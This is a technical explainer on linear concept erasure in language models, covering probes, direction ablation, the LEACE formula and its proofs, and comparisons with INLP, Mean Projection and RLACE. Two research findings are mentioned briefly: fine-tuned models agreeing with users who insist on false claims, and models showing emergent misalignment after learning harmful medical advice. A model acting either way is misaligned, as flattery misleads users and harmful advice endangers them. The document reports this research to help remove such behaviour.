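# Linear concept erasure, and why removing one direction at one layer can leave a learned behaviour in place

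## Layers, directions and what removal means

Linear concept erasure is a way of editing the numbers inside a neural network while the network runs. The edit targets one property, such as the gender of the person a text describes or the part of speech of a word, and it succeeds if no linear classifier can recover that property from the numbers afterwards. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, gave a formula that achieves this with the smallest possible average change to the numbers. (LEACE is short for least-squares concept erasure.)

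One reason to erase a concept is fairness, for example to prevent a classifier that sorts biographies by profession from using gender or race. Another is to find out what a model relies on. If a language model gets worse at predicting words once information about parts of speech is removed, it was probably using that information. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a test that researchers still use. More recently, researchers have tried to remove unwanted behaviour. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026), for instance, edits a model's internals so that it agrees less often with a user who insists on a false claim.

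The word "removed" causes the most confusion when it is applied to a model's behaviour. A researcher can find and delete a direction, yet the model may still give bad advice. This can happen for several different reasons, and telling them apart requires some technical concepts.

### Hidden states and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Most current language models are transformers, a kind of network that passes these vectors through a stack of layers. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. A hidden state has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

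A layer does not replace the hidden state. It computes an update and adds it on:

new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

The state after layer 20 is the token's original vector plus everything the first twenty layers added to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats this running sum, the residual stream, as the channel through which all layers communicate. Whatever one layer writes stays there until another layer cancels it, and the stream has so many dimensions that different layers can write to different parts of it without interfering with each other. Deleting information from one place may therefore fail, because the same information may also be stored elsewhere in the stream, and any later layer can write it again.

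The attention output comes from a set of attention heads that run in parallel. These heads are the only part of a layer that moves information between tokens. Each head takes information from the hidden states of some tokens and adds it to the hidden state of another. In "Maria said that she", for example, a head might add information about "Maria" to the hidden state of "she".

The other part of the layer is the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, also known as the feed-forward block. It treats each token separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, puts every entry of the result through a nonlinear function (in the original transformer, a function that sets negative numbers to zero), and multiplies by a second matrix:

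MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here σ is the nonlinear function, and the matrices W and offsets b are weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Because σ is nonlinear, an MLP can respond to patterns in the hidden state that no linear classifier would detect.

A model gets most of its abilities from a long first training on general text. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later training on a narrower set of examples, and it can introduce unintended behaviour. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the internals of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that many worrying behaviours first appear during fine-tuning. One example is emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns to give one narrow kind of harmful answer starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects too. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) studied a small chat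 model fine-tuned on harmful medical advice and measured such misalignment in 38.9% of its free-form answers.

### Concepts, probes and separators

Barez and colleagues define a concept broadly, as a reusable unit of information that can be recognised in different contexts, whether or not humans have a word for it. Erasure methods need a narrower definition because they work from labelled examples. Here, a concept, usually written Z, is a labelled property of the input or of the model's behaviour, such as noun or verb, male or female, or good or bad medical advice. The labels reflect somebody's idea of the concept, and the network may use a slightly different one. A blog post by EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE, gives the example of truth, where people's misconceptions affect which statements they label as true or false.

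To find out whether hidden states carry a concept, researchers train a probe. They run the network on labelled examples, store the hidden states from one layer, and fit a classifier that predicts the label from the stored vectors. The network itself does not change. A linear probe for a concept with two classes computes a score

score = w·h + b

where w·h is the dot product (multiply matching entries of w and h, then add up), and it assigns one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. All the probe's knowledge of the concept is in the vector w. Moving a hidden state along w changes the score, and moving it at right angles to w does not. The direction of w is therefore the separator: the direction along which this classifier tells the classes apart.

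The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction. The survey finds decent support for a weak version, that this holds for some concepts, but also a fair number of counterexamples to the claim that it holds for all of them. Some concepts seem to spread over several subspaces or lie along curves.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) points out that a probe is trained separately from the network. Researchers train the network on its own task, freeze it, and then train the probe on the hidden states, without using the network's original task. Even perfect probe accuracy therefore shows only that the information is available, not that the network uses it. A hidden state can carry information left over from earlier layers that no later layer uses.

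### Deleting a direction

The obvious next step is to interfere. Take the separator, scale it to length 1, and subtract from every hidden state its component along that direction:

h' = h − (h·w)w

Direction ablation subtracts a hidden state's component along a chosen direction. In two dimensions, let the direction be w = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and let the hidden state be h = (2, 1). Then h·w = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so the component of h along w is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), and subtracting it leaves h' = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of h' with w is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. A second hidden state, (5, 0), has a dot product of 3 with w, and subtracting its component along w leaves (3.2, −2.4), whose dot product with w is also 0. A probe that scores by w now gives both states the same score. Ablation removes only the component along w, so the states still differ in what remains, where the second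 is four times as long as the first.

If the model does worse at some task after the erasure, that alone proves little, because almost any damage to hidden states makes a network worse. The standard safeguard is a random control, which applies the same kind of edit along an equal number of random directions for comparison. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, did this with BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. BERT predicted 94.12% of words correctly before any edit and 90.18% after they erased coarse part-of-speech information with LEACE. When they removed twelve random directions instead, it still got 93.95%, so the loss of about four points comes from erasing the part-of-speech information rather than from editing the hidden states in general.

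Random removal can also do more damage than targeted removal. The same researchers tried INLP (iterative nullspace projection), an older method that fits a probe, removes its direction, and repeats until probes fail. For fine-grained parts of speech they needed 765 projections, which lowered BERT's accuracy at predicting words to 14.6%. But 765 random projections lowered it to 4.86%, so the first drop doesn't show that BERT relies heavily on parts of speech. The hidden states of standard-size BERT have only 768 dimensions, so there can't have been much left to predict words with in either case.

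Deleting an equal number of random directions is not always a fair comparison either. Hidden states vary far more along some directions than others, and deleting a direction along which they hardly vary has almost no effect. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, therefore adds controls that use random directions with variance within 20% of the variance along the probe's direction. It also helps to check that the control edit had some effect. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gives an example of a good control, in which deleting a random direction changed the wording of 42 of 50 completions in one run and 44 of 50 in another, but did not change the behaviour of interest.

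### Four things that "removing" can mean

Direction ablation is an operation on vectors. People who report removing a concept may mean this operation or one of three other things.

They may mean that the concept has become unreadable, which is a claim about information and always relative to some class of classifiers. If no linear classifier beats a constant guess, the term is linear guardedness. A more powerful classifier might still succeed on the same hidden states. Checking the claim requires training a new probe after the edit, because the old probe's failure is not enough evidence.

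"Removing a direction" may also refer to steering, which adds a vector to the hidden state instead of subtracting one. The edit is h' = h + a·u, where u is a unit vector and a sets the strength. A common choice for u is the difference between the average hidden state with the concept and the average without it. EleutherAI's post gives a reason for this choice. Under mild conditions, any linear classifier that beats a constant guess must have a separator that makes an acute angle with that difference, so a push along it raises the score of every such classifier, including whichever one the network might be using. Steering with a negative a pushes the model away from the concept but doesn't remove the information about it. A fixed a moves every hidden state by the same amount, so the two classes stay exactly as far apart as they were, and a new probe at that layer does as well as the old one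 did. Steering tests whether a direction is sufficient to cause a behaviour, while ablation tests whether it is necessary.

Or they may mean that the model has stopped doing something, which is a claim about its outputs. One checks this by having the model answer many questions and counting how often it still does it. Measuring hidden states cannot replace that count.

People slide between these meanings all the time, usually in the hope that one brings the next along with it. Often it doesn't.

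Deleting a direction that a probe uses does not always make the concept unreadable, as a small example from Jiang shows. Suppose a hidden state stores the same label twice, so that h = (1, 1) for one class and h = (−1, −1) for the other, and the probe uses only the first coordinate, w = (1, 0). Ablating that direction gives (0, 1) and (0, −1). The original probe no longer works, but a new one can recover the label perfectly from the second coordinate. If the probe had instead used the diagonal, w = (0.707, 0.707), ablation would have sent both classes to (0, 0), leaving no way to distinguish them. Both probes were perfect before ablation, so accuracy can't be used to choose which direction to delete.

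Trained networks behave like the first case. Jiang trained a small transformer to track how deeply brackets are nested, deleted the probe's direction at its first layer and fitted a new probe. The new probe scored 1.000, the same as before the deletion, yet the model's accuracy on the task fell by close to a third. An ablation can therefore substantially impair a behaviour while the concept stays fully readable, so a drop in performance is not evidence that the information has gone.

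Making a concept unreadable to probes can also leave behaviour unchanged, sometimes because the model does not use the concept at that layer. Elazar and colleagues edited BERT's final hidden states to remove information about whether a word begins a phrase. Probes had read this information with 85% accuracy, but after the edit they did no better than always giving the more common answer. BERT's word-prediction accuracy went from 94.00% to 94.21%. The most likely explanation is that BERT does not use phrase boundaries at that point, and that if it uses them at all, it does so in earlier layers.

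Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's summary vectors of short biographies, so that linear classifiers could only guess at it, and measured the effect on a classifier that predicts each person's profession. Before the edit, the rate at which it recognised people's professions correctly differed between women and men by 0.198 (a root-mean-square average over professions). Erasure reduced this gap to 0.084, but it rose to 0.158 when they refitted the profession classifier on the edited vectors, even though no linear classifier could read gender from them. This can happen because the gap compares women and men within each profession. Linear erasure gives women as a whole and men as a whole the same average vector, but it does not do so for female and male nurses.

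That classifier was a single linear step on top of the edited vectors. A behaviour has more ways to survive inside a transformer, because the edited states pass through further layers. An MLP may detect a nonlinear trace of the concept. Later layers may recompute the concept from information that the edit did not touch. Or the behaviour may come from many heads and MLPs that each contribute a little, so that removing any one contribution has little effect. In all these cases the behaviour persists after the edit, so telling them apart requires measuring separately what a classifier can still decode and what the model still does.

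## When no linear classifier can recover a concept

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues formally define linear guardedness as the condition that no linear classifier can predict a concept better than a constant guess. They prove that this condition holds exactly when every class of the concept has the same average hidden state. Comparing these averages is therefore enough to tell whether any linear classifier could succeed, without training one.

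### The best constant guess

Write X for a hidden state drawn at random from one layer, and Z for its label, which is one of k classes. A linear classifier gives each class a score,

s(X) = WX + b

where W has one row, and b one entry, for each class. A loss function L(s, Z) turns the scores and the true label into a penalty. Training looks for the W and b with the lowest expected loss, E[L(s(X), Z)], where E stands for the average over the whole distribution of hidden states and labels.

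Logistic regression, a common choice for probes, uses the cross-entropy loss. It turns the scores into probabilities,

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₖ))

and charges −log p for the true class, so a confident wrong answer costs a lot.

A constant guess is a classifier with W = 0, which gives the same scores b to every hidden state. The trivially attainable loss is the lowest expected loss that such a classifier can reach. Under cross-entropy, the best constant guess outputs the class frequencies. Its loss is log 2, or about 0.693, when two classes are equally common, and 0.325 when one of the two makes up 90% of the examples. A probe with a loss of 0.4 has therefore learned something in the balanced case, but in the unbalanced case it does worse than a guess that ignores the hidden state.

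Hidden states linearly guard a concept if, for every convex loss, no choice of W and b gets below the trivially attainable loss. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of two sets of scores is never larger than the average of their two losses. Cross-entropy, squared error and the hinge loss used in support vector machines are all convex. Counting mistakes is not convex, because the penalty jumps from 0 to 1 as a score crosses a threshold, so the definition doesn't cover accuracy directly.

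The idea is older than *LEACE*. *Null It Out* (2020), the paper that introduced INLP, already looked for a "linear guarding function" that removes the linear dependence between hidden states and labels. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, gave the first formal definition that Belrose and colleagues build on. It uses V-information, a measure from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). For a family V of classifiers, V-information is the amount by which the best achievable cross-entropy falls once the classifier may look at X:

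V-information = (best loss without X) − (best loss with X)

Ravfogel and colleagues call a concept guarded if using X lowers the best achievable loss by less than a small number ε. The best loss without X is the trivially attainable loss, so for cross-entropy, the definition Belrose and colleagues give in *LEACE* is equivalent to the concept being guarded for every ε above zero. They extend the definition to all convex losses.

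### Five equivalent conditions

They prove that the following conditions are equivalent, provided that every class has a nonzero probability and X has a finite mean:

- X linearly guards Z.
- For every convex loss, the trivially attainable loss is the best that a linear classifier can do.
- All classes have the same mean: E[X | Z = j] = E[X] for every class j.
- Each entry of X has zero covariance with each entry of Z, where Z is a list with a 1 for the true class and 0 for the others.
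- Every linear classifier shows statistical parity, meaning that its average scores are the same in every class.

The first two statements are equivalent, but this takes a short argument because guardedness is formally defined by comparing X with every random vector that could replace it. X guards Z if no replacement would leave the best linear classifier with a higher loss. If the zero vector replaces every hidden state, each classifier outputs only b, so the lowest possible loss is the trivially attainable one. No replacement can force a higher loss than that, because a classifier can always set W = 0. X therefore guards Z exactly when the best linear classifier on X does no better than the trivially attainable loss.

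The proof that equal means imply guardedness uses Jensen's inequality: the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Take any linear classifier and apply the inequality within class j:

E[L(WX + b, j) | Z = j] ≥ L(W·E[X | Z = j] + b, j)

The right-hand side is the loss the classifier would have if every hidden state in class j equalled the class mean. If all the class means equal E[X], then the scores W·E[X | Z = j] + b are the same for every class, so they are a constant guess. Averaging over the classes shows that the classifier's loss is at least the loss of this constant guess, which is at least the trivially attainable loss.

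The converse needs only cross-entropy. Suppose the best linear classifier under this loss is a constant guess. Its probabilities pᵢ are then the same for every hidden state, and small changes to W or b cannot lower the expected loss, so all its derivatives are zero. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the score sᵢ is pᵢ − 1 when i is the true class and pᵢ when it is not. For the offset bᵢ this gives

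P(Z = i)(pᵢ − 1) + P(Z ≠ i) pᵢ = 0

For row i of W, each term also picks up a factor X, because WX is what enters the score:

P(Z = i)(pᵢ − 1) E[X | Z = i] + P(Z ≠ i) pᵢ E[X | Z ≠ i] = 0

The first equation allows one to replace P(Z = i)(pᵢ − 1) in the second with −P(Z ≠ i) pᵢ, which leaves

P(Z ≠ i) pᵢ (E[X | Z ≠ i] − E[X | Z = i]) = 0

With two or more classes, neither P(Z ≠ i) nor pᵢ can be zero, so the bracket must be zero. The mean of class i therefore equals the mean of everything outside class i, so both equal E[X]. The same holds for every other class.

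If logistic regression cannot beat the class frequencies on the full distribution, no linear classifier trained with another convex loss can either. Failure with the hinge loss doesn't rule out success with other losses. Suppose one class has examples at −1, 0 and 1 on a line and the other has a single example at 0.5. The class means are 0 and 0.5, so the concept is not guarded, and logistic regression finds a sloping fit that beats the class frequencies. But a support vector machine, which uses the hinge loss, gets its lowest loss from a constant score in favour of the larger class. Someone who tested only with a support vector machine would wrongly conclude that the concept was gone.

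The covariance condition follows from the way Z is written. Because Zⱼ is 1 in class j and 0 elsewhere, the average of XᵢZⱼ is P(Z = j) E[Xᵢ | Z = j]. Subtracting E[Xᵢ] E[Zⱼ] gives

Cov(Xᵢ, Zⱼ) = P(Z = j) (E[Xᵢ | Z = j] − E[Xᵢ])

Since P(Z = j) is above zero, the covariance is zero exactly when the mean of entry i within class j equals its overall mean. Researchers who design edits mostly work with this covariance condition. *MidSteer* (2026), for example, treats erasure as finding a transformation that makes these covariances zero, and the LEACE formula starts from the same requirement. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) had earlier found a special case for linear regression. With a single numerical target, the covariance between input and target is one vector, and once a projection removes that direction, linear regression can no longer use the input to predict the target.

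If every class has the same mean, every linear classifier satisfies statistical parity, because its average score in class j is W·E[X | Z = j] + b. Conversely, if every linear classifier satisfies statistical parity, so does the one that outputs X itself, with W the identity and b = 0. Its average scores are the class means, so the class means are equal.

### Four points before and after

An appendix of *LEACE* contains a data set of four hidden states, each with two entries and a label of +1 or −1. The label always equals the second entry minus the first, so a probe with w = (−1, 1) predicts the label without error.

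The table compares deleting the direction of the probe's separator, (−1, 1), with deleting the direction of the difference between the class means, (0, 1). The last row gives the lowest mean squared error that a linear fit to the labels can reach. A constant guess has an error of 1.

| | Original | Separator deleted | Mean difference deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label +1 | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 0) |
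| Label +1 | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, 0) |
| Label −1 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
| Label −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, 0) |
| Mean of class +1 | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| Mean of class −1 | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) |
| Best squared error | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

As in Jiang's example, deleting a perfect probe's separator leaves the concept readable, here only partly, because the class means still differ. A new linear fit gets the error down to 0.8. Deleting the mean difference makes the two means equal, and the best fit goes flat. With weight w on the first entry and offset b, the average squared error over the four edited points works out to

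1 + w² + b²

Any slope makes the fit worse, whatever its sign, so the best choice is w = 0 and b = 0.

This edit is called Mean Projection. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposed it before Belrose and colleagues proved their theorem, and found that a single projection guarded gender in word vectors about as well as INLP did with 35. By the theorem, one was enough because a concept with two classes has only one mean difference, and removing it satisfies the condition exactly. However, Mean Projection is not the smallest edit that satisfies the condition, even on these four points.

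### Equal means and useful scores

In the last column of the table, the two classes are identical, so no classifier could tell them apart. Equal means don't usually make classes identical. Suppose one class has three examples at 0 on a line, and the other has examples at 1, 1 and −2. Both means are 0, so the concept is linearly guarded, and logistic regression gives every example the same probability. Yet a rule that assigns examples above 0.5 to the second class and the rest to the first classifies five of the six correctly.

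The same happens with AUROC, the probability that a random member of one class scores higher than a random member of the other, with ties counting half. A useless score gets 0.5. The two examples at 1 score higher in six of the nine pairs here, and the example at −2 scores lower in the other three, so the AUROC is 0.67. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that equal means do not make every linear score uninformative under AUROC, because AUROC measures ranking, not expected convex loss. A probe trained to the optimum with logistic loss outputs a constant on the data used for the erasure, so its AUROC there is exactly 0.5 by construction. That result checks the arithmetic of the edit but gives no evidence about new data.

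Convex losses and rankings disagree here because of the example at −2. Any slope that lowers the loss on the two examples at 1 raises it at least as much on the one at −2. With larger samples the disagreement can be extreme. If one class has 100 examples at 0, and the other has 99 at 1 and one at −99, the means are equal, but a threshold at 0.5 still classifies 199 of the 200 correctly. Equal means rule out only perfect separation, since that would require the average scores to differ. Real hidden states are probably seldom this lopsided, but *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* describes Mean Projection as susceptible to outliers and also tries a median-based version.

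Statistical parity has the same gap. In the six-point example, both classes have an average score of 0, but a threshold of 0.5 accepts two thirds of one class and none of the other. People who worry about fairness usually care about the decisions, so Ravfogel and colleagues add a separate definition based on accuracy. Under it, a concept is guarded if no linear classifier's accuracy exceeds that of the best constant guess by more than ε. They prove that if a concept is guarded in this sense and its two classes are equally common, the decisions of any linear classifier with two possible outputs are nearly independent of the concept. The differences between the two classes in how often each output occurs add up to at most 4ε.

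### What the theorem assumes

Every average in the theorem is over the true distribution. In practice, researchers estimate the class means from a sample, and an edit that makes the sample means equal leaves a small difference between the means on new data. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish four claims in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*: that the class means in a sample are equal, that one fitted probe fails, that every linear classifier fails, and that the hidden states are statistically independent of the concept. Researchers studying erasure often establish one of the first two claims but write as if they had established the third.

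The theorem also takes the labels as given. It covers a list of classes, and for a numerical concept, such as a person's age, it guarantees only a result about squared error. More importantly, it equalises the classes only over the whole population, which is why a gap within professions could survive in the biographies. He and colleagues work out the effect on a collection of 19,237 chest X-rays in which some patients have a collapsed lung and some have a chest tube, a common treatment for it. About 88% of the X-rays with a tube show a collapsed lung, against 11% of those without. Suppose a linear score for collapsed lung is d higher, on average, in patients who have the condition, whether or not they have a tube. The group with tubes would then score 0.77d higher on average than the group without. Guarding the tube requires the two averages to be equal, so among patients with the same diagnosis,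 those with a tube must score 0.77d lower. The tube can then be read from the score within each diagnosis, although not over the whole population.

He and colleagues prove the general result that if a concept is associated with a task, and the edited states keep any linear information about the task, the concept cannot be linearly guarded both overall and within each class of the task.

The theorem applies to the hidden states of one layer and to linear functions of them. If the class means are equal, they remain equal after any matrix multiplication and any added offset, so a purely linear network could never recover the concept. A nonlinear step can make them unequal. Even picking the highest of several linear scores is nonlinear, and Ravfogel and colleagues construct a four-class classifier of this kind whose answers completely reveal a guarded concept. An MLP's nonlinear function can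 make the means unequal even when applied to a single entry. In the earlier six examples, the first class has values 0, 0, 0 and the second has 1, 1, −2. The MLP in the original transformer would set the negative number to zero, changing the second class to 1, 1, 0. The class means are then 0 and 0.67, so a linear probe on the MLP's output can read the concept again.

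## How LEACE finds what to remove

Mean Projection makes the class means equal, but it often changes hidden states more than it has to. In the four-point data set from *LEACE*, the second entry of each point equals the first entry plus the label. Mean Projection sets the second entry to zero, which removes the label along with a harmless copy of the first entry. Replacing the second entry with the first would be enough. The points then become (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, 1) and (−1, −1), both classes have the mean (0, 0), and the average squared distance between old and new points is 1, compared with 2 for Mean Projection. LEACE is a formula that finds the best replacement of this kind for any data set.

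### Which edits guard a concept

LEACE chooses among affine edits, which multiply a hidden state by a matrix and add an offset:

r(x) = Px + b

Zero covariance between hidden states and labels is equivalent to linear guardedness, so the covariance after the edit is what matters. Write Σ_XZ for the cross-covariance matrix, which has the covariance between entry i of X and entry j of Z in row i and column j. Then

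Cov(PX + b, Z) = PΣ_XZ

Adding a constant doesn't change a covariance, so the offset b drops out. The edit therefore guards the concept exactly when PΣ_XZ = 0, meaning P maps every column of Σ_XZ to the zero vector.

Each column of Σ_XZ points from the overall mean to the mean of one class, so P has to remove every direction in which a class mean differs from the overall mean. With k classes, at most k − 1 of these directions are independent, because the differences, weighted by class frequency, sum to zero. A concept with two classes has one such direction, and the 18 part-of-speech labels in one of Belrose and colleagues' BERT tests have 17. INLP removed 360 directions in the same test, and probes still did better than always guessing the most common label.

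Many matrices P satisfy PΣ_XZ = 0, including the zero matrix, which turns all hidden states into the same vector. Belrose and colleagues therefore look for the edit with the smallest mean squared change, E‖r(X) − X‖², reasoning that a small change is likely to preserve the other information in the hidden state.

### Whitening, projecting and going back

The squared change is a sum over the entries of the hidden state, and each row of P affects only one entry. The problem therefore splits into a smaller one for each entry of X, which is to find the linear combination of all the entries that is uncorrelated with the label and as close as possible to the original entry.

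This is easy if the hidden state consists of coordinates U₁, U₂, … that are uncorrelated with each other, all have variance 1, and of which only U₁ correlates with the label. Suppose the original entry is c₁U₁ + c₂U₂ + … and the edited one is a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … . The mean squared difference between them is

(a₁ − c₁)² + (a₂ − c₂)² + …

The edited entry is uncorrelated with the label only if a₁ = 0, because a₁ multiplies the only term that correlates with the label. The other coefficients are unrestricted, so the optimal edit leaves them unchanged.

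Real hidden states don't come in such coordinates, but whitening produces them. If Σ is the covariance matrix of X, multiplying the centred hidden states by A = Σ^(−1/2) gives every direction the same variance and removes all correlations. (If some directions have no variance at all, A is a pseudoinverse instead, and LEACE leaves those directions alone.) The full procedure has five steps:

1. Centre the hidden state by subtracting the overall mean μ.
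2. Whiten it by multiplying by A.
3. Project it orthogonally onto the space spanned by the columns of AΣ_XZ, which keeps only the part that correlates with the concept.
4. Undo the whitening by multiplying by A⁻¹.
5. Subtract the result from the original hidden state.

With Q for the projection in step 3, this is

r(x) = x − A⁻¹QA(x − μ)

Each entry of the hidden state is optimized separately, so weighting the entries differently doesn't change the best edit. Belrose and colleagues prove that the same edit is optimal for every distance measure that comes from an inner product, so nobody has to decide in advance which directions of the hidden state to protect most.

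### Reading along one direction and moving along another

For a concept with two classes, the label can be a single number, and the cross-covariance matrix shrinks to one vector s = Cov(X, Z). This vector points along the difference between the two class means. The projection in step 3 is then onto the single vector As. Since A is symmetric and A² = Σ⁻¹,

Q = A s sᵀ A / (sᵀΣ⁻¹s)

Putting this into the formula cancels the whitening on the left and leaves

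r(x) = x − s · sᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (sᵀΣ⁻¹s)

Everything after the dot is a single number that determines how far to move the hidden state. It depends on the dot product of x − μ with Σ⁻¹s, the weight vector that least-squares regression finds when it predicts the label from X. LEACE measures the concept along this weight vector but moves the hidden state along s, the difference between the class means, whereas direction ablation uses the same direction for both.

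Take two equally common classes with means (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Over both classes together, each entry has variance 2 and the two entries have covariance 1, so Σ has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). If the labels are +1 and −1, then s = (1, 0). (Labels of 1 and 0 would halve s, but its length cancels out of the formula.) The inverse of Σ has the rows (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3), which gives

Σ⁻¹s = (2/3, −1/3)

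sᵀΣ⁻¹s = 2/3

For the hidden state (3, 2), the dot product with Σ⁻¹s is 2 − 2/3 = 4/3. Dividing by 2/3 gives 2, so LEACE moves the point two units along s, from (3, 2) to (1, 2).

The five steps give the same point. The overall mean is zero, so centring changes nothing. Whitening turns (3, 2) into (1.943, 0.943) and s into (0.789, −0.211). Projecting the whitened point onto the whitened s gives (1.577, −0.423). Undoing the whitening turns this into (2, 0), and subtracting that from (3, 2) leaves (1, 2).

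The same calculation for a general point gives r(x) = (x₂/2, x₂). The second entry has the same mean in both classes, so no linear classifier can use it on its own to predict the label. But it correlates with the first entry, and the best linear prediction of x₁ from x₂ is x₂/2. LEACE replaces the first entry with that prediction, which keeps the part of the first entry that can be recovered linearly from the second. The mean squared change is the variance of x₁ − x₂/2, which is 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

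The table compares this with deleting the separator and with Mean Projection.

| | Separator deleted | Mean Projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads along | (2, −1) | (1, 0) | (2, −1) |
| Moves along | (2, −1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (3, 2) becomes | (1.4, 2.8) | (0, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Class means become | (0.2, 0.4) and (−0.2, −0.4) | both (0, 0) | both (0, 0) |
| Mean squared change | 1.2 | 2 | 1.5 |

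Deleting the separator makes the smallest change but leaves the class means different, so a new probe can still find the concept. Mean Projection moves points in the right direction, but how far it moves each point depends on the point's position along the difference of means, which also reflects variation unrelated to the concept.

Expressing the change as a share of the total variation makes it easier to compare edits across models. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) divides the squared change by the total squared distance of the hidden states from their mean. By this measure, LEACE changes 37.5% of the variation in the example and Mean Projection changes 50%.

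LEACE's advantage over Mean Projection depends on how the hidden states vary. The mean squared change is ‖s‖² / (sᵀΣ⁻¹s) for LEACE and sᵀΣs / ‖s‖² for Mean Projection. These are equal if s is an eigenvector of Σ, meaning that the difference of means lies along a principal axis of the hidden states. Otherwise LEACE makes the smaller change.

### Why the projection is oblique

In the example, LEACE moves each point horizontally onto the slanted line x₁ = x₂/2. Points already on the line stay where they are, so the edit is a projection. It is an oblique projection because the points don't move at right angles to the line.

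Earlier methods used orthogonal projections because these move each point to the nearest point of a given line or subspace. But guarding a concept only requires that P map the direction s to zero, whichever line the points land on. Mean Projection also maps s to zero, but because it is orthogonal, it has to put every point on the vertical line x₁ = 0. LEACE instead uses the line that the points can reach with the least movement on average.

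An oblique projection can make a hidden state longer, which an orthogonal one never does. For example, LEACE sends (0, 4) to (2, 4). When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer in turn, the hidden states at certain layers of some models grew until the computation broke down. To prevent this, they check whether the edit would raise the total variance of the hidden states. If it would, they mix in enough of the matching orthogonal projection to bring the variance back to its original value. The mixture still linearly erases the concept because both matrices send Σ_XZ to zero.

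In exact arithmetic, this check should always pass, because LEACE splits each entry into two uncorrelated parts and drops one, which cannot increase the entry's variance. The growth in variance probably comes from rounding errors in inverting a nearly singular covariance matrix.

LEACE uses labels to estimate Σ_XZ but doesn't need them afterwards, so it can edit hidden states from new, unlabelled text. If every new hidden state has a label, a method that Belrose and colleagues call Oracle LEACE can make an even smaller edit. It shifts all members of a class by the same amount, so that the class mean equals the overall mean. In the example, it subtracts (1, 0) from every member of one class and adds it to every member of the other, for a mean squared change of 1. Labels are rarely available when a model is in use, so Oracle LEACE is mostly an option for data that someone has already labelled.

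### How other linear erasers compare

INLP needs so many rounds because deleting a separator generally brings the class means closer together without making them equal, as the table above shows. In this two-dimensional example, deleting (2, −1) leaves all hidden states on a single line, along which the means still differ. A second round deletes that line too and sends every hidden state to (0, 0), so all other information is lost as well. A real model has far more dimensions, but extra rounds still remove other information from its hidden states.

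RLACE, the method from *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, searches for an orthogonal projection of a fixed rank that maximizes the loss of the best linear classifier. It trains the projection and the classifier against each other by gradient descent, whereas LEACE needs only means and covariances.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used RLACE and INLP to erase information about correctness from five language models. Before the edits, AUROC ranged from 0.766 for GPT-2 to 0.941 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. After RLACE removed one direction, it was between 0.479 and 0.505, which is about chance. After 32 rounds of INLP, it was still between 0.58 and 0.75. RLACE's result suggests that removing one well-chosen direction was enough, and that INLP left information behind because the directions it removed were poorly chosen, not because the concept occupied more than 32 directions.

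Spectral attribute removal (SAL), like LEACE, starts from Σ_XZ. It finds perpendicular directions that span the columns of this matrix and removes them with an orthogonal projection. Removing all of them guards the concept. With two classes there is only one direction, and SAL is the same as Mean Projection. For more classes, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues describe a version of Mean Projection that removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's mean and the mean of all the other classes.

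SAL, Mean Projection and LEACE all map the same directions to zero and differ only in where they place the resulting points. A new linear classifier trained on the edited states can learn exactly the same scores whichever method is used. In the example, Mean Projection produces (0, x₂) and LEACE produces (x₂/2, x₂), and multiplying either vector by a fixed matrix gives the other.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves this in general. If two projections map the same directions to zero, a linear classifier refitted without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) makes the same predictions after either one. LEACE's smaller change can therefore help only when the edited states go to something that doesn't adapt freely, such as the remaining layers of a language model or a classifier trained before the edit.

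### Protecting a task while erasing a concept

The smallest change on average can still damage information that someone wants to keep. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure this kind of damage by erasing one concept with LEACE and checking how much harder it becomes to predict another. Let m be the amount by which the best probe's loss is lower than that of the best constant guess. The interference is then

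interference = 1 − (m after erasure) / (m before erasure)

It is 0 if the erasure leaves the second concept as readable as before and 1 if it makes that concept unreadable.

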